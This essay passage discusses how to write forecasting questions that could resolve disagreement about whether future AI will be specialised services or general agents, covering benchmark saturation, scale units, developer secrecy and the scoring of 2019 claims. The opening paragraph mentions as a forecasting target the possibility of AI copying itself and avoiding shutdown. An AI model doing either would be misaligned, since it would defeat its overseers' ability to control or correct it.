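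One of their best short-term questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. Questions about commonly discussed subjects, such as AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of its abilities, were less useful. This fits the present debate, since both futures include rapid automation. The questions whose answers would most change each side's mind also tended to differ.

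*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests that shared questions often fail to resolve disagreements because people may divide the world up in different ways. Barnett and Kokotajlo had this difficulty with ChatGPT, which one saw as many bounded AIs and the other as copies of a single model. They could give the same probability to every sample question and still disagree about which future had arrived. Each side should therefore also write some questions in its own terms, as long as the other agrees that the criteria are clear.

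### Words, scales and secrets

"Service" and "agent" can both be interpreted broadly enough to fit nearly any outcome. Claude is both when it repairs a program within a budget, so the answer to whether "services" do most of the work will depend on who resolves the question. A simple safeguard is to have two people from opposite sides classify ten existing systems before forecasting begins, and to rewrite the definition if they disagree about more than one system. Manifold's *Will AGI come from a company whose primary product involves selling* needed a check like this because it defines AGI as a single model that can do any "Human-complete" task, a term that one reader had to search for.

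Some benchmarks become useless before a question about them resolves. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2, so a question about the best score before 2027 could hardly distinguish between the two views. The Metaculus forecast in late October was 96.5%, with a range of 94.4% to 98.3%. The Remote Labor Index could also saturate if scores keep rising as quickly as they have, so the first sample question can switch to cost.

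Even an unsaturated scale may not have fixed units. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that we can often tell which of two AI models is better but not by how much. If two people score 6 and 4 out of 10 on a maths test, the first is probably better at maths but not necessarily 50% better. An increase from 20% to 30% on a benchmark may likewise represent more or less progress than one from 70% to 80%.

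Lewis applies the same argument to indexes that combine many benchmarks. GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's index went from 2.7 to 150 because Epoch AI changed the scale. A question about whether any model would reach 150 could therefore have changed meaning overnight. The hours in METR's time horizon aren't fixed units of ability either. If they were, the improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all previous AI progress combined.

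Questions about which system does better, or about quantities such as dollars, are therefore safer than questions about the size of an improvement. The five-point margins in the sample questions avoid some of this problem, because they compare two systems on the same test at the same time. But Lewis also notes that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the current leading models. The leading models in 2028 will probably be general, so new tests might measure little of what specialists do best.

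Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that a general factor may be largely a proxy for model size. If so, it would be an especially risky basis for a forecast. A question about whether one factor explains 80% of the variance could resolve yes simply because the sample included both very small and very large models. Kearns also describes research in which changing the names in arithmetic problems, or paraphrasing questions, drastically altered models' scores. Unpublished questions help guard against memorisation, but the panel should also reword some of them.

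Developers control much of the evidence. Kearns cites a finding that companies distorted the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, by reporting their results selectively. Anthropic's redactions also affected what the public learned from METR's study of the company. The sample question about learning in use has the same weakness, because a company that updates weights during customers' work may keep that secret. An answer of no would be weaker evidence than the table suggests, unless an independent evaluator had enough access to check.

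### Two claims from 2019

A simple way to test the method is to rewrite old claims as questions and see how they would have resolved. In 2019, Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. A forecaster could have asked, "On 30 November 2026, will the best system on the leading test of paid work in at least three fields consist of separately trained specialists?"

This would have resolved no, because the best system in Anthropic's comparison on the Remote Labor Index was Claude Fable 5.2, a general model. But Anthropic published both the model and the comparison, so a strict panel would have wanted an independent source. The panel would also have needed a rule for systems that contain several models under one name.

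Drexler also expected developers to separate learning from use by releasing fixed versions of their systems. A question to test this might have been "On 30 November 2026, will the leading companies sell general models whose weights stay fixed while customers use them?" It would have resolved yes, in Drexler's favour.

Suppose a supporter of the 2019 report had given each event a probability of 0.8, and a critic had given 0.4 to the first and 0.6 to the second. The supporter's Brier scores would be 0.64 and 0.04, for an average of 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% both times. The critic's average would be 0.16. The supporter would do worse because of one confident mistake, on the first event.

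The second claim is also harder to word as a question than it looks. In 2019, a question writer could easily have asked whether leading AI systems would "learn while in use", assuming this meant changing their weights. But external memory is now common, so that question would have resolved yes, against Drexler. If the supporter had given it a probability of 0.2 and the critic 0.4, their average scores over the two questions would have been 0.64 and 0.26. Whether Drexler's claim counted as a success would have depended on the distinction between using external memory and changing weights, which few people had a reason to make at the time.

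This distinction looks obvious in hindsight, but the sample questions for 2028 probably have similar gaps. One precaution is to write two or three versions of each important question, have people forecast all of them, and put little weight on any result that changes with the wording.
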